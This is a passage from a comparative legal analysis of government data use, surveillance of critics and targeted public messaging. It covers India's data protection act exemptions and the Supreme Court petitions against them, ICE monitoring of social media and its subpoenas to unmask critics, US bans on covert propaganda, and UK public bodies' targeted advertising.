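In August 2026, Anandan reports, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a petition by A.A. Rahim, a member of parliament, about more intrusive police methods at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site. Rahim objects to the police using live facial recognition, smart glasses and fingerprint collection on protesters, and alleges that two private companies store the data. Anandan expects section 17(1)(c) to cover such work when the act takes effect, so that the act would have "nothing to say about it". The duty to keep the data secure would still apply, which would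 give protesters some protection if private companies do hold their fingerprints, but it would not help a protester find out why the police had taken hers.

The case is about surveillance, and nobody has alleged that the Delhi police send protesters tailored messages to persuade them. But it may lead the court to say how far the Constitution limits police collection of data at political events, regardless of what the data protection act permits.

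### The challenge in the Supreme Court

Constitutional limits are the main check on the Indian state's use of personal data, both now and for any agency that the government later exempts. They come from *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, the 2017 case in which nine Supreme Court judges held that privacy is a fundamental right. Under that ruling, the state may intrude on privacy only if a law permits the intrusion, the aim is legitimate, and the intrusion is proportionate to that aim. Proportionality includes choosing the least restrictive option available, according to the *Case Brief* by the industry body DSCI.

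The 2018 Hub might well have failed the requirement of legality, since a tender is not a law. The 2023 act gives the government the statute it lacked. A notice under section 17(2)(a) would probably meet the requirement, and state security is a legitimate aim. Economic Laws Practice accepts both points and expects proportionality to be the difficulty.

The firm's best argument is that police investigating a crime under section 17(1)(c) must still keep the data secure, so an agency exempted for public order should have to do the same. Parliament evidently thought that an investigation could succeed under this duty, and the government would have to explain how dropping it helps state security. A court would also want to know which data the exemption covers, how many people it affects and how long it lasts. A notice that only named the agency would give the judges none of this information.

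Venkatesh Nayak, a transparency campaigner, brought the question to the court on 2 February 2026. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), the petition attacks sections 17(1)(c) and 17(2) for enabling a "surveillance regime" without safeguards or review. It also challenges:

- the government's role in choosing the Board;
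- section 36, which lets the government demand information from any controller, and the rule that lets it forbid the controller to tell the person concerned;
- the power to fine only for "significant" breaches, a word that the act does not define;
- the change to the Right to Information Act.

DSCI lists four other petitions, from journalists and campaigners for open government.

On 16 February a bench of three judges, led by Chief Justice Surya Kant, issued notice, formally asking the government to respond. It refused to suspend the act in the meantime and referred the case to a larger bench. But Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that a bench of three judges again heard the case on 7 August. They concentrated on the right to information. Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether the law could ban disclosure of all digital personal information or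 had to "adopt a proportionate approach".

News publishers joined the challenge in October with a different complaint, that the act has no exemption for journalism, as Roy and Chatterjee (2026) explain in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*. On 27 October the court asked the government to respond to them too. Reports differ slightly on how it handled their request for a stay. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reports that the court issued notice on the request, while EconoTimes' *India’s Supreme Court Issues Notice on Publishers’ Data Law Challenge* (2026) reports that it declined interim relief. Both can be true if the judges chose not to suspend the act while they waited for the government's answer. They listed the publishers' case for 17 November with the older petitions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice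 to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

The reported exchanges in August and October were about openness and the press, which affect whether anyone can find out about a campaign such as Viksit Bharat Sampark. But a ruling confined to those subjects would leave the exemptions for state agencies unchanged.

### The government's answer

In public, the government mostly defends the act as balanced. In the statement of reasons attached to the bill, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that the law must protect personal data and also recognise the need to use it for lawful purposes. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, describes the final system as "practical and innovation-friendly" and says that 6,915 comments on the draft Rules helped to shape it. Neither statement explains why a security agency should be exempt from every duty in the act.

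Vaishnaw came closer to an explanation in 2023, when he argued that officials cannot stop to collect consent during a natural disaster and that the police cannot ask a suspect for it. Both points are right, but neither requires section 17(2)(a). Section 7(h) already covers disasters without exempting anyone from the act, and the point about suspects supports an exemption like section 17(1)(c), perhaps with the word "necessary" added.

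The government has a stronger argument that striking down the power now would be premature. It has apparently exempted no agency, section 17 is not in force, and any notice will have to appear in the gazette, where citizens can read it and challenge it. Judges often prefer to wait for a real case, and they could better judge from an actual notice whether the government means to use the power narrowly.

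This works only for exemptions that depend on a notice. Section 17(1)(c) will apply to every police force in the country from the day it takes effect, and no gazette notice will show when officers rely on it. Someone whose data the police have used under it may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

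## United States: monitoring criticism and making messages without a general privacy law

The United States has no general data protection act, so its federal agencies do not need exemptions like those India's government can grant. About twenty states have broad privacy statutes, but those regulate businesses. The main privacy laws for federal agencies are the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs their records on individuals, and the E-Government Act of 2002, which requires them to write privacy impact assessments.

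The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the best-documented American case, because it both monitors online criticism of its immigration officers and uses AI to make public messages. There is no public evidence that it combines the two, for instance by aiming tailored messages at the critics it has identified.

### The Privacy Act and public posts

Congress passed the Privacy Act a few years after Americans learned that the US Army had kept files on civilian protesters. The act covers federal agencies, even when a contractor keeps the files for them. It protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it generally doesn't protect a student on a visa.

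Most of the Privacy Act's duties apply to a "system of records", meaning a group of records that staff actually look up by a person's name or other personal identifier. The agency must publish a notice describing each system, keep only the information it needs for a purpose set by statute or presidential order, and let people see and correct their records.

How much of this applies to a public post depends on what the agency does with it. Suppose a US citizen who teaches in Ohio posts under her own name that immigration officers are thugs, and a contractor for their agency finds the post.

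1. The contractor reads the post and moves on. The agency has no record of her, so the act does not apply. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, is little help either, since courts do not usually regard reading a public post as a search.
2. The contractor adds the post to a count of the day's hostile posts, without her name. A bare count is not a record about her.
3. The contractor saves a screenshot that shows her name, and files it by date. The agency now has a record, but if staff only ever look it up by date, it is not in a system of records, and she has no right under the act to see or correct it.
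4. The contractor opens a file under her name. The full set of duties now applies, unless the agency has issued a rule exempting the system. Units whose main work is criminal law enforcement can exempt their systems from most of the act, including her right to see the file, and a narrower exemption covers other investigative material.

Section (e)(7) of the act could still help her at the third and fourth steps. It forbids agencies from keeping records that describe how anyone exercises First Amendment rights, including freedom of speech. The ban applies however the agency files the record, and an agency cannot exempt itself by rule. On paper, the 1974 act is stricter than the GDPR about public speech, because section (e)(7) has no exception for it, while the GDPR's ban on using data about political opinions does not cover what people have manifestly made public.

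But an agency may keep such a record if a statute expressly authorises it, if the person agrees, or if the record is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. Courts have often read the law enforcement exception broadly. In 1986 a federal appeals court let the Internal Revenue Service keep notes on a tax protester's public speeches, though the agency was not investigating him for any specific offence. Appeals courts disagree about whether an agency may keep a record that is no longer pertinent. One held in 1996 that it may, if the record was pertinent when collected. Another, in 2019, ordered the FBI to expunge a 2004 memo about the editors of the website Antiwar.com because it no longer served any investigation.

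Anyone who sues for damages under the Privacy Act must show that the agency broke it intentionally or wilfully, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that emotional distress alone does not count as damage. Constitutional challenges to monitoring are also difficult. In a 1972 case about Army surveillance, the Court held that people could not sue merely because knowing about it discouraged them from speaking. They needed a more specific injury, such as a punishment or a threat of one.

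Section 208 of the E-Government Act also requires an agency to assess privacy risks for any information technology that handles identifiable information, as the Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring* explains. The agency must normally publish the assessment, but it writes the assessment itself, and no independent regulator has to approve it.

Agencies have sometimes skipped even this assessment. The department's inspector general found that its immigration agency had used phone location data without one, according to ScheerPost's *DHS is buying access to real time location data* (2026). The Biden administration then banned purchases of such data, but the agency has since obtained access to location data again. Outsiders can do little about a missing assessment. In 2019 an appeals court rejected a privacy group's lawsuit over one because the group could not show that its members had suffered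 the kind of harm section 208 was written to prevent.

### What ICE asked contractors to do

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the part of DHS that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. Early in 2025 The Intercept reported that ICE wanted contractors to monitor the internet for threats to its leaders, staff and buildings, and for "negative" discussion of the agency. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Set Up A Social Media Dragnet* (2025) quoted another requirement, facial recognition that could use one photograph to find a person across several platforms.

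ICE's more detailed work statement of May 2025 named nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Bluesky and Reddit, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). Contractors had to log critical mentions of the agency every day and grade the attitude of posts about it as favourable, unfavourable or neither. They also had to follow how a person's mood, subjects and rate of posting changed over periods ranging from days to months. Focal News' *ICE Plans Real-Time Social Media Surveillance, Berkeley Investigation Reveals* (2026) lists psychological profiles, exact locations and the recovery of deleted messages.

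Rating posts as positive or negative is sentiment monitoring. Singapore's transport council does this to learn what commuters in general think, but ICE also asked for information about the individuals who posted.

In August 2025 ICE's privacy impact assessment allowed two of its units to continuously monitor public social media posts. Homeland Security Investigations normally works on crimes such as trafficking and smuggling. The Office of Professional Responsibility investigates misconduct by ICE's own employees, so it is an odd choice to monitor the public. But it also looks into threats against staff, which gives it some reason to read hostile posts. The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the assessment to public attention on 1 December 2026 in *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'*.

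Agents and contractors may take screenshots and write daily intelligence reports. According to the Monitor, the assessment gives the purpose as finding "potential threats and dangerous activities" that could disrupt ICE's lawful work. ICE will not directly notify the people whose posts it captures. The assessment advises anyone who wants to avoid collection to stop posting or restrict who can see their posts. YAC News reports that both units' tools search for keywords based on threats, and that the Office of Professional Responsibility may also run one-off searches on members of the public it is targeting.

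The assessment describes a search for threats, but the work statement requires a search for criticism. A post calling ICE officers thugs is a negative reference but not a threat, and section (e)(7) would be a serious obstacle to keeping it with the teacher's name attached. ICE could answer that it has to read criticism to find the threats within it. That is a fair argument for reading the teacher's post, and perhaps for counting it, but a poor one for keeping her name once someone has seen that she threatened nobody.

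Tech Policy Press' *Does ICE data surveillance violate human rights law* argues more broadly that no federal statute authorises ICE's digital surveillance on its present scale. If that is right, ICE cannot use the exception in section (e)(7) for records that a statute expressly authorises. It would have to rely on the law enforcement exception instead, and therefore claim that it is looking for threats.

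### What is known to operate

On 22 September 2025, ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility awarded Amivero, a small firm in Virginia, an order for internet threat monitoring worth up to $8.19 million over three years. Sixteen companies bid. YAC News reports that ICE has so far committed $3.4 million and that federal contract data show an average of 15 full-time staff on the work.

A contract shows that ICE is paying for a service, but a Wall Street Journal investigation of August 2026, based on federal documents, contractors and former agents, gives better evidence of what the service produces. According to YAC News's summary, the investigation found that the office coordinated much of ICE's campaign against online critics, and that its contractors write daily reports and compile dossiers on people they flag. Where possible, the dossiers include the person's date of birth, workplace,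 Social Security number, vehicle registration and criminal history.

Daily reports and dossiers on individuals therefore exist. The public does not know whether the contractors also deliver the more ambitious items in the work statement, such as psychological profiles and long-term tracking of a user's emotions.

A dossier of this kind is a record under the Privacy Act, and it belongs to a system of records if staff look it up by name. The person it describes could ask for a copy, but ICE could refuse if it has exempted the system.

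A separate ICE plan to monitor social media around the clock is at an earlier stage. Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) describes a request for information from companies that could do the monitoring. Agencies use such requests to learn what the market offers before deciding whether to buy anything. Patel and Ruppert, two analysts at the Brennan Center, write in *ICE is monitoring and tracking dissenters on social media* that the monitoring teams would mainly look for leads to help ICE locate people.

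The use of AI is most clearly documented at the other authorised unit, Homeland Security Investigations. It has a five-year, $5.7 million contract to license Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform that Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) describes as AI-driven. The company claims to analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. The contract's stated purpose is to investigate organised crime, trafficking and terrorism. Patel and Ruppert find this less reassuring than it sounds, because a presidential memo of September 2025 directed federal law enforcement to focus on ideologies that supposedly motivate domestic terrorism, including extremism on migration and opposition to border control.

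No public document shows that AI selects or rates posts under the Amivero order. Fifteen people cannot read nine platforms unaided, so software must do much of the sifting, but that software could be an ordinary keyword search. The State Department has been more open about its plans, promising to use AI in its "Catch and Revoke" programme to screen visa holders' posts for support of Hamas, as the Brennan Center notes. The Privacy Act does not generally protect visa holders.

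### Attempts to identify critics

ICE has also tried to identify its anonymous critics. It first used administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency issues without a judge's signature. DHS sent hundreds of them to technology companies in a year, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). The ACLU represents several of the people concerned.

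One critic, called John Doe in the court papers, had emailed a government lawyer working on immigration cases. About four hours later, DHS subpoenaed Google for information about his account, and two and a half weeks after that, two agents and a police officer came to his home to question him about his opinions, according to the ACLU's *Notice of Dismissal* (2026). He asked a court to cancel the subpoena, and DHS withdrew it. His lawyers knew of four earlier cases like it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*.

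Withdrawal helps the person who sued, but, as with India's Social Media Communication Hub, no judge rules on whether the government acted lawfully.

DHS has also sought the name, location and online activity of a Canadian critic living in Canada, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Doe v. Mullin*. The Privacy Act would be of little use to him as a foreigner abroad, and his case depends on whether DHS had the power to make the demand.

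Other critics had given their names. In January 2026, after agents shot dead two US citizens in Minneapolis, David Streever of Rochester, New York, emailed the head of ICE and compared him to a notorious Nazi. ICE agents visited Streever's home and gave him a written warning to "discontinue" his criticism, and agents visited him again in New York City (Sundaram, 2026, *An ICE critic's email prompted a visit to the man's NY home*). In September, Judge Rudolph Contreras found that the government's threats had probably violated the First Amendment, and temporarily barred it from carrying them out or making similar ones.

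Paigelynn Gonyea, who makes online videos in New York, had posted the name of the agent who killed one of the Minneapolis victims. In June two agents approached her while she was working at a polling place and asked her to take down the post and sign a warning. A DHS spokesperson said she had broken federal law by publishing the agent's address. Gonyea denies publishing the address, and prosecutors have not charged her, according to Focal News.

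After users and companies resisted the administrative subpoenas, the government turned to grand juries. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides in secret whether prosecutors may bring charges. Prosecutors usually issue its subpoenas without a judge's oversight, and its secrecy rules make them harder to challenge. The ACLU has identified 35 such subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta, and suspects there are many more. All 35 came from an inquiry that prosecutors in Washington call "Investigation 18".

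Four anonymous users sued on 16 November 2026, on behalf of everyone whose identity investigators have sought or will seek. They argue that the investigation violates the First and Fourth Amendments (Robinson, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, 2026). The government has until 14 December to respond, and Chief Judge James Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January 2027 about whether to halt the subpoenas (Free Speech Center, *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that the investigation exists to punish dissent, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

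### Threats to staff

ICE says its purpose is to protect its staff. A spokesperson told Robinson that ICE investigates "all credible threats" to employees and their families, and called the accusation that it is trying to suppress free speech "categorically FALSE". The department also says that some subpoenas concerned doxxing, the publication of officers' private details. Townhall, a conservative site, argues that agencies should be able to find threats before anyone acts on them, which would also protect bystanders, but it accepts that federal agencies have misused such powers before.

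Real violence against immigration officers is a good reason for some monitoring, and even the ICE critics Patel and Ruppert write that attacks on officers must be investigated. One plaintiff in the lawsuit responded to an ICE-related shooting in New York by writing, "Burn ICE to the ground." American law does not treat every violent phrase as a crime, and the Supreme Court has protected political exaggeration since the 1960s, but an investigator could reasonably examine that post. Pursuing another plaintiff, a student, would be much harder to justify if the student had only sworn at ICE and the president.

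The department's figures are weaker than its argument. It says death threats against its officers have risen by 8,000%, but YAC News reports that it declined to give the annual number behind the percentage. Without that number the percentage means little, since a rise from one threat to 81 would produce it. ICE published four examples to support the claim, and Patel and Ruppert read one or two of them as possible death threats. One of the others was a voicemail from a caller who hoped that ICE officers' children would be deported by mistake.

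Staff safety could explain a subpoena about an anonymous threat, but it doesn't explain why ICE told Streever, whose name it already had, to stop criticising the agency. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of the department, told the Monitor that potential threats could not justify "wholesale monitoring and collection of personal information".

The critics have so far won by relying on the First Amendment and on limits to the subpoena power, which help people most when they know the government has targeted them. If the Ohio teacher's screenshot is in a daily report but no official ever contacts her, she has a decent claim under section (e)(7) but no obvious way to learn about it.

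### AI in the department's own messages

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The department's January 2026 inventory lists Google's Veo 3, which generates video with sound from a written description, and Adobe Firefly, which generates and edits images and video. Staff use both for public affairs material. This is stronger evidence of persuasive AI than anything on the public record in Singapore, Malaysia or India. But the inventory does not link the tools to particular posts, so it does not show whether AI made any given video on the department's accounts.

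The White House posted the best-known example of an altered image that same month. Federal agents had arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Minnesota. The homeland security secretary posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. The White House then posted what appeared to be the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing. The New York Times ran both through detection software, which classified the first as genuine and the second as manipulated. A White House communications official responded to criticism by writing that "the memes will continue".

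ICE intended to spend $100 million within a year on targeted recruitment advertising, according to an internal plan that The Washington Post obtained in December 2025. It would pay online influencers and use geofencing, which shows advertisements to people whose phones are in a chosen place, such as a gun show or the area around a military base. It also wanted to reach people interested in tactical gear and combat sports. The plan does not show how much ICE actually spent or whether AI wrote or chose the advertisements. Armies recruit in similar ways, and people can ignore a job advertisement. But an agency that can find likely recruits this way could use the same method to find people likely to support its policies.

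Privacy law covers very little of this activity. A Veo 3 video of heroic officers at a border fence uses nobody's personal data, so neither the Privacy Act nor the GDPR applies to it, even if it is false.

The recruitment campaign depends on personal data about where phones are. But if an advertising company finds the people, ICE holds no record of them. The Privacy Act has no equivalent of Europe's rule on joint controllers, because it covers the records an agency holds itself and the systems a contractor operates for it.

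The arrest photograph is different because it shows an identified woman, Levy Armstrong. It would be a record about her if an agency kept it with her name. But most courts to consider the question have held that the president's immediate staff are not an "agency" under the Privacy Act, so she would probably have no claim against the White House under that law. She could not easily sue the government for libel either, because the statute that lets people sue the United States for its employees' wrongs excludes libel and misrepresentation.

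### The bans on propaganda

Since 1951 Congress's spending laws have banned the use of public money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. Congress never defined the phrase, so its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), interprets it. The GAO applies the ban to three kinds of material: publicity that exaggerates the agency's importance, purely partisan material, and covert propaganda, in which the agency hides from the audience that it is the source.

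GAO gives agencies broad discretion on the first two. In 2004 it reviewed health department advertisements and flyers promoting a new law on drug benefits for older people. It found notable omissions and other weaknesses, but held the materials lawful because the department had a duty to inform the public about the benefits. A message can therefore be one-sided without breaking the ban, as long as it has some connection to the agency's job.

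GAO has, however, ruled against covert propaganda. Later in 2004 it ruled against the same department over ready-made television reports about the same law. Local stations broadcast them, and viewers could not tell that the "reporter" worked for a government contractor. In 2005 GAO ruled against the Education Department, which had paid a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote its school reforms without telling his audience about the payment.

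The closest precedent for AI campaigns dates from 2015, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) held that the Environmental Protection Agency had engaged in covert propaganda. The agency had used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many supporters' accounts at the same moment, with their permission. The message supported the agency's water policy and reached about 1.8 million people. GAO objected because the supporters knew the agency had written it but their followers did not.

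On that reasoning, a federal agency that used a language model to pose as a thousand invented citizens would break the ban. So would an agency that paid influencers to praise ICE and let them present the praise as their own. After the television reports, Congress also required any ready-made news story to include a clear notice of which agency produced or paid for it. That requirement would cover a story with a synthetic presenter.

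The ban on covert propaganda is harder to apply to the altered photograph, because the White House posted it from its own account and did not hide the source. The picture may have deceived viewers about whether Levy Armstrong had cried, but the ban concerns who is speaking, not whether the picture is true. It also does not require a label saying that AI made or changed an image. The same would apply to a video that an agency generates with Veo 3 and posts under its own seal.

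A related ban stops agencies from spending money to urge the public to lobby Congress about pending legislation. GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had also broken this ban, by linking to advocacy groups' appeals. An American labour department that wanted to raise the retirement age could therefore praise the idea in as many AI-written versions as it liked, but could not tell people to ask their representatives for it.

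GAO has little power to enforce any of this. It reviews spending afterward, often at the request of a member of Congress, and issues a legal opinion that does not bind the executive branch. In 2005 the Justice Department told agencies that they need not follow GAO's view of the television reports, because it did not consider a purely factual report to be propaganda. An agency that has broken the ban has also spent money unlawfully and is supposed to report that to Congress and the president. The statute on unlawful spending carries criminal penalties, but nobody appears ever to have been prosecuted under it. The main deterrent is public embarrassment, which has less effect on an administration that does not mind the criticism.

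The Information Quality Act of 2000 lets people ask an agency to correct inaccurate information it has published. But the government's guidelines under the act exclude press releases, where an agency is most likely to be trying to persuade people, and an appeals court held in 2006 that the act gives people no enforceable right to a correction.

### The government's right to speak

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing the teacher for her opinion, but not from answering her. In a 2009 case about monuments in a public park, the Supreme Court said that the free speech clause "does not regulate government speech". The government may choose a viewpoint, promote it with public money, and refuse to promote the opposite one.

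This doctrine is sound because no government could carry out a policy if it had to argue just as hard against that policy. A health department that warns people not to smoke, for example, should not have to fund an advertisement in favour of smoking. The Court has said that people who dislike what the government says can vote for a different government.

One limit on the doctrine is that officials may persuade private companies but not coerce them. In April 2026 a federal judge found that the Justice Department and DHS had probably coerced Apple and Facebook into removing platforms on which people shared information about ICE operations, according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026). The department replied that such apps endanger officers, The Indiana Lawyer reports. Another limit is that agencies may not violate their employees' rights. In November 2025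 another judge held that the Education Department had done so when it rewrote employees' automatic email replies during a government shutdown to blame Democrats. Neither limit helps a citizen whose only complaint is that a government video is misleading.

Voters can judge the government by what it says only if they know which messages come from it. In 2005, the Supreme Court considered beef advertisements that the government controlled but that carried the name "America's Beef Producers". The majority held that the advertisements were still government speech. Three justices dissented, arguing that people cannot hold a government to account for a message if it conceals that the message is its own. GAO's rule on covert propaganda partly addresses this concern for federal agencies.

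It does not deal with targeting. An advertisement that prominently names ICE may still appear only on phones at a gun show, so voters elsewhere never see it and cannot judge it.

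## United Kingdom: targeted advertising by public bodies

British public bodies also buy advertisements shown only to chosen groups, but they do so under a general data protection law. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the European Union, and the Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it. Ministries and councils have to comply. The act has a separate part for police forces, and the intelligence agencies face much lighter rules.

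Most of what the public knows about this advertising comes from Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh and several co-authors. They call it "influence government" when public bodies use the advertising industry's data and targeting tools to change how citizens behave, and "influence policing" when the police do this.

### What the researchers could see

The first study, *Influence government* (Collier, Flynn and colleagues, 2021), drew on 154 public documents, including training material, council strategies, contractors' websites and accounts of 30 campaigns. Collier, Flynn and colleagues (2022) developed it into a journal article with the same title. They acknowledge that agencies have reason to exaggerate their successes and that such documents are less likely to cover unsuccessful campaigns.

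Later studies had better evidence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a library of advertisements about politics and social issues, including many from British public bodies. *Influence Policing* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) combined some 12,000 entries from the library with interviews and documents from Police Scotland's communications team. *Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected 15,325 advertisements from 363 public bodies. Some campaigns used hundreds of these advertisements, so there were far fewer campaigns.

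Approved researchers can see which audience categories an advertiser picked, and roughly how much it spent and how many times the advertisement appeared. They cannot see whether an official or a contractor picked the categories, or why. The library also leaves out Google and smart speakers, so it covers neither of the two campaigns described below.

Many of the advertisements gave ordinary public information. Manchester's council told older residents about "heat banks", for example, and the Metropolitan Police targeted particular London postcodes with advertisements about concerns residents there had raised. Others were more inventive, such as a 2015 campaign that put fake celebrity profiles on the dating app Tinder and invited young people who matched with them to register as organ donors.

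Meta does not let advertisers select people directly by religion or ethnicity, but public bodies have used other criteria to reach these groups. Tower Hamlets, a council in east London, wanted to invite Muslims to an event about hate crime. It selected people who were interested in subjects such as Quran reading and hijab fashion, or who engaged heavily with online content during Ramadan. It excluded people interested in gambling or in certain right-wing American commentators. Collier and colleagues call this combination of criteria a "patchwork profile". For one day in March 2021, the government also advertised intelligence jobs in postcodes with large Black populations, probably to recruit a more diverse staff. Both purposes are easy to defend, but the same method would also work for sending these groups a hostile message.

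The campaign that Collier and colleagues consider most harmful came from the Home Office, the interior ministry. It tried to frighten migrants in France and Belgium out of crossing the Channel in small boats. The ministry divided them into about 550 audiences, some with fewer than 1,000 people, by language, recent travel and interests such as Afghan football. Meta took the advertisements down because they lacked the label it requires on political advertising. They entered the public advertisement library only because Meta noticed the omission.

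Some of these advertisements appeared as far away as Mexico and Jordan. An advertiser chooses categories, but Meta's software selects who sees the advertisement, partly by learning who responds. Collier and colleagues therefore describe choosing categories as "more akin to an AI prompt than a deterministic instruction". This automated selection is the best-documented use of AI in the campaigns they studied. The library does not show whether AI wrote any of the text.

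### Warning teenagers about cybercrime

The National Crime Agency (NCA) ran Google adverts to stop young people from buying illegal denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or a rival gamer offline. The adverts appeared when people aged 14 to 20 with an interest in gaming searched for such a service, and warned that the NCA could act against buyers.

The agency developed the campaign over six months with behavioural psychologists, using what it had learned from its investigations. It also used YouTube videos and paid articles on gaming sites, and linked the advertisements to gaming convention hashtags. Some of the illegal services carried Google advertising to earn extra money, so the NCA's warnings appeared on their websites.

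Google held the data on what people searched for and what interested them. The NCA chose the age range, the interest and the search terms, and Google's software found the people who matched. With this kind of advertising, the police normally see totals rather than names.

A 15-year-old who saw the notice could tell that it came from the NCA and guess that his search had triggered it, but he could not tell that his age and interest in games had also played a part, or whether the agency knew who he was. Collier and colleagues warn that people who receive such messages may think the police suspect them personally. The boy had some reason to worry, because the NCA was also using online surveillance to identify young people at risk of becoming involved in cybercrime, and officers visited their homes to talk to them and their parents.

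Google announced in 2021 that it would stop advertisers from targeting under-18s by age, gender or interests. The National Crime Agency could no longer use those criteria to target a 15-year-old, though it could still show him ads based on his search terms. This limit is company policy, which Google could change.

### Fire-safety messages for candle buyers

The evidence for the second campaign is much thinner. The Government Communication Service, the professional body for government communications staff, said in a training podcast that the Home Office had identified people who had recently bought candles and played them fire-safety messages through their smart speakers. Hitchcock (2021), in *Study finds government using personal data to target messages*, reports this only as a claim made in the podcast. The 2021 briefing by Collier and colleagues mentions candles in one place and matches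 in another. None of these accounts names the companies involved or gives the number of people who heard the message.

A shop or online platform must have held the purchase records. If one company, possibly Amazon, sold both the candles and the speakers, it could have matched the buyers without giving the Home Office any names. If the candle records came from a separate retailer, someone had to link its customers to the owners of particular speakers, which would have been more intrusive. Either way, the Home Office apparently chose candle buyers as the audience.

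A woman who heard the message was less likely than the teenager to realise that it was targeted. He had just searched for an illegal service, while she had only gone shopping and could reasonably have assumed that everyone was hearing the same advice. If she had asked the Home Office for her data, it might truthfully have answered that it had none. The Home Office's *Cookies and privacy* notice for its fire-safety website, last modified in 2023, would not have told her more, because it covers only data that people provide through the website.

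### Why data protection law has little grip

Privacy law mostly concerns who holds personal data, who sees it and where it goes. Collier and colleagues argue that this focus fits targeted advertising badly, because the platform keeps the profiles and the police see only broad categories. A public body can therefore influence someone without learning anything about them.

The public body may still be subject to data protection law. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook page was a joint controller, sharing responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data, because it had helped to decide whose data Facebook would analyse. This applied even though the operator saw only anonymous statistics. British courts still take account of EU rulings from before Brexit. On the 2018 ruling's reasoning, the Home Office was probably a joint controller if it asked a company to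 find candle buyers.

But a ministry that is a controller can easily find a legal basis, because public tasks under the 2018 act include any "function of the Crown, a Minister of the Crown or a government department". Preventing fires is plainly such a function, so a British ministry does not need a specific statute telling it to run the campaign, whereas an Indian ministry relying on section 7(c) would have to name a law. The British ministry must still show that it needs to use the data. The candle campaign could be challenged on this point, since the ministry could have played the message to everyone or asked manufacturers to print it on the box. A candle buyer who did not know why she heard the message would be unlikely to bring that challenge.

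The absolute right to refuse direct marketing is also of little use, because the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises that promotional messages a public body needs for its public task are not direct marketing. A citizen may do better by objecting to the platform. In 2025 Meta settled a case brought by Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, and agreed to stop using her data to target advertisements at her. The regulator had supported her argument. Anyone who wins the same concession avoids targeted advertisements from all advertisers, including the government.

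Data protection law constrains public bodies more when they use their own records. Collier and colleagues found that public bodies had combined operational data, such as records of fire service call-outs, with commercial data to decide whom to target. A fire service that does this with names or addresses has to justify reusing personal data it collected for another purpose. It also has to justify uploading a list of people so that a platform can find others like them (a "lookalike" audience). In 2023 Collier and colleagues thought this practice seemed to comply with the law, depending on the legal basis.

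Tower Hamlets deliberately assembled an audience of Muslims, which is hard to describe as anything but targeting by religion. The 2018 act allows sensitive data, such as religion, to be used for government functions when there is a substantial public interest, and a meeting about hate crime might well qualify. But the council never held a list of the Muslims it reached, so a resident who asked it for her file would have found nothing about her religion.

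Even when a public body breaks the law, the regulator is unlikely to fine it. Since 2022 the regulator has generally preferred reprimands, because fines would come out of money for public services.

### What the 2025 act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025 and has taken effect in stages. It kept the main structure of British data protection law and created no exemption for government communications, but it lets companies share data with public bodies more easily.

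The act lists "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. A company using personal data for one of these no longer has to weigh its reasons against the interests of the people concerned. Public authorities cannot use this legal basis for their own tasks, but a company can rely on it to give a public body data that the body says it needs for a public task. If the Home Office asked a retailer for a list of candle buyers today, the retailer could refuse, or agree without first weighing its customers' interests.

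The act also loosens purpose limitation. It lists certain reuses of data, including those necessary to prevent crime, that count as compatible with the original purpose. A council that wanted to use old housing records to target an anti-crime campaign would now have a better argument that this reuse is compatible. Promoting a government policy is not on the list, though ministers can add to it with parliament's approval.

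Neither change matters much to campaigns in which the data stays with the platform, since the public body never needs to ask for it.

### Intelligence agencies and the monitoring of disinformation

A separate part of the 2018 act covers the domestic security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. They must have a lawful ground for using personal data, but can set aside most other principles and people's rights when national security requires it. Ministries and police forces can also claim national security exemptions. The 2025 act broadened the police exemption and allows ministers to let police bodies work jointly with the intelligence agencies under the agencies' rules.

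A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that national security requires an exemption. Someone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal considers only whether the minister had reasonable grounds. The regulator publishes certificates unless the text itself is too sensitive.

This power is narrower than the Indian government's power to exempt a whole agency by notice, because a British exemption covers data only where national security requires it. But a certificate may describe that data in general terms and apply to future uses, so a citizen would struggle to tell from it whether an agency was analysing her posts.

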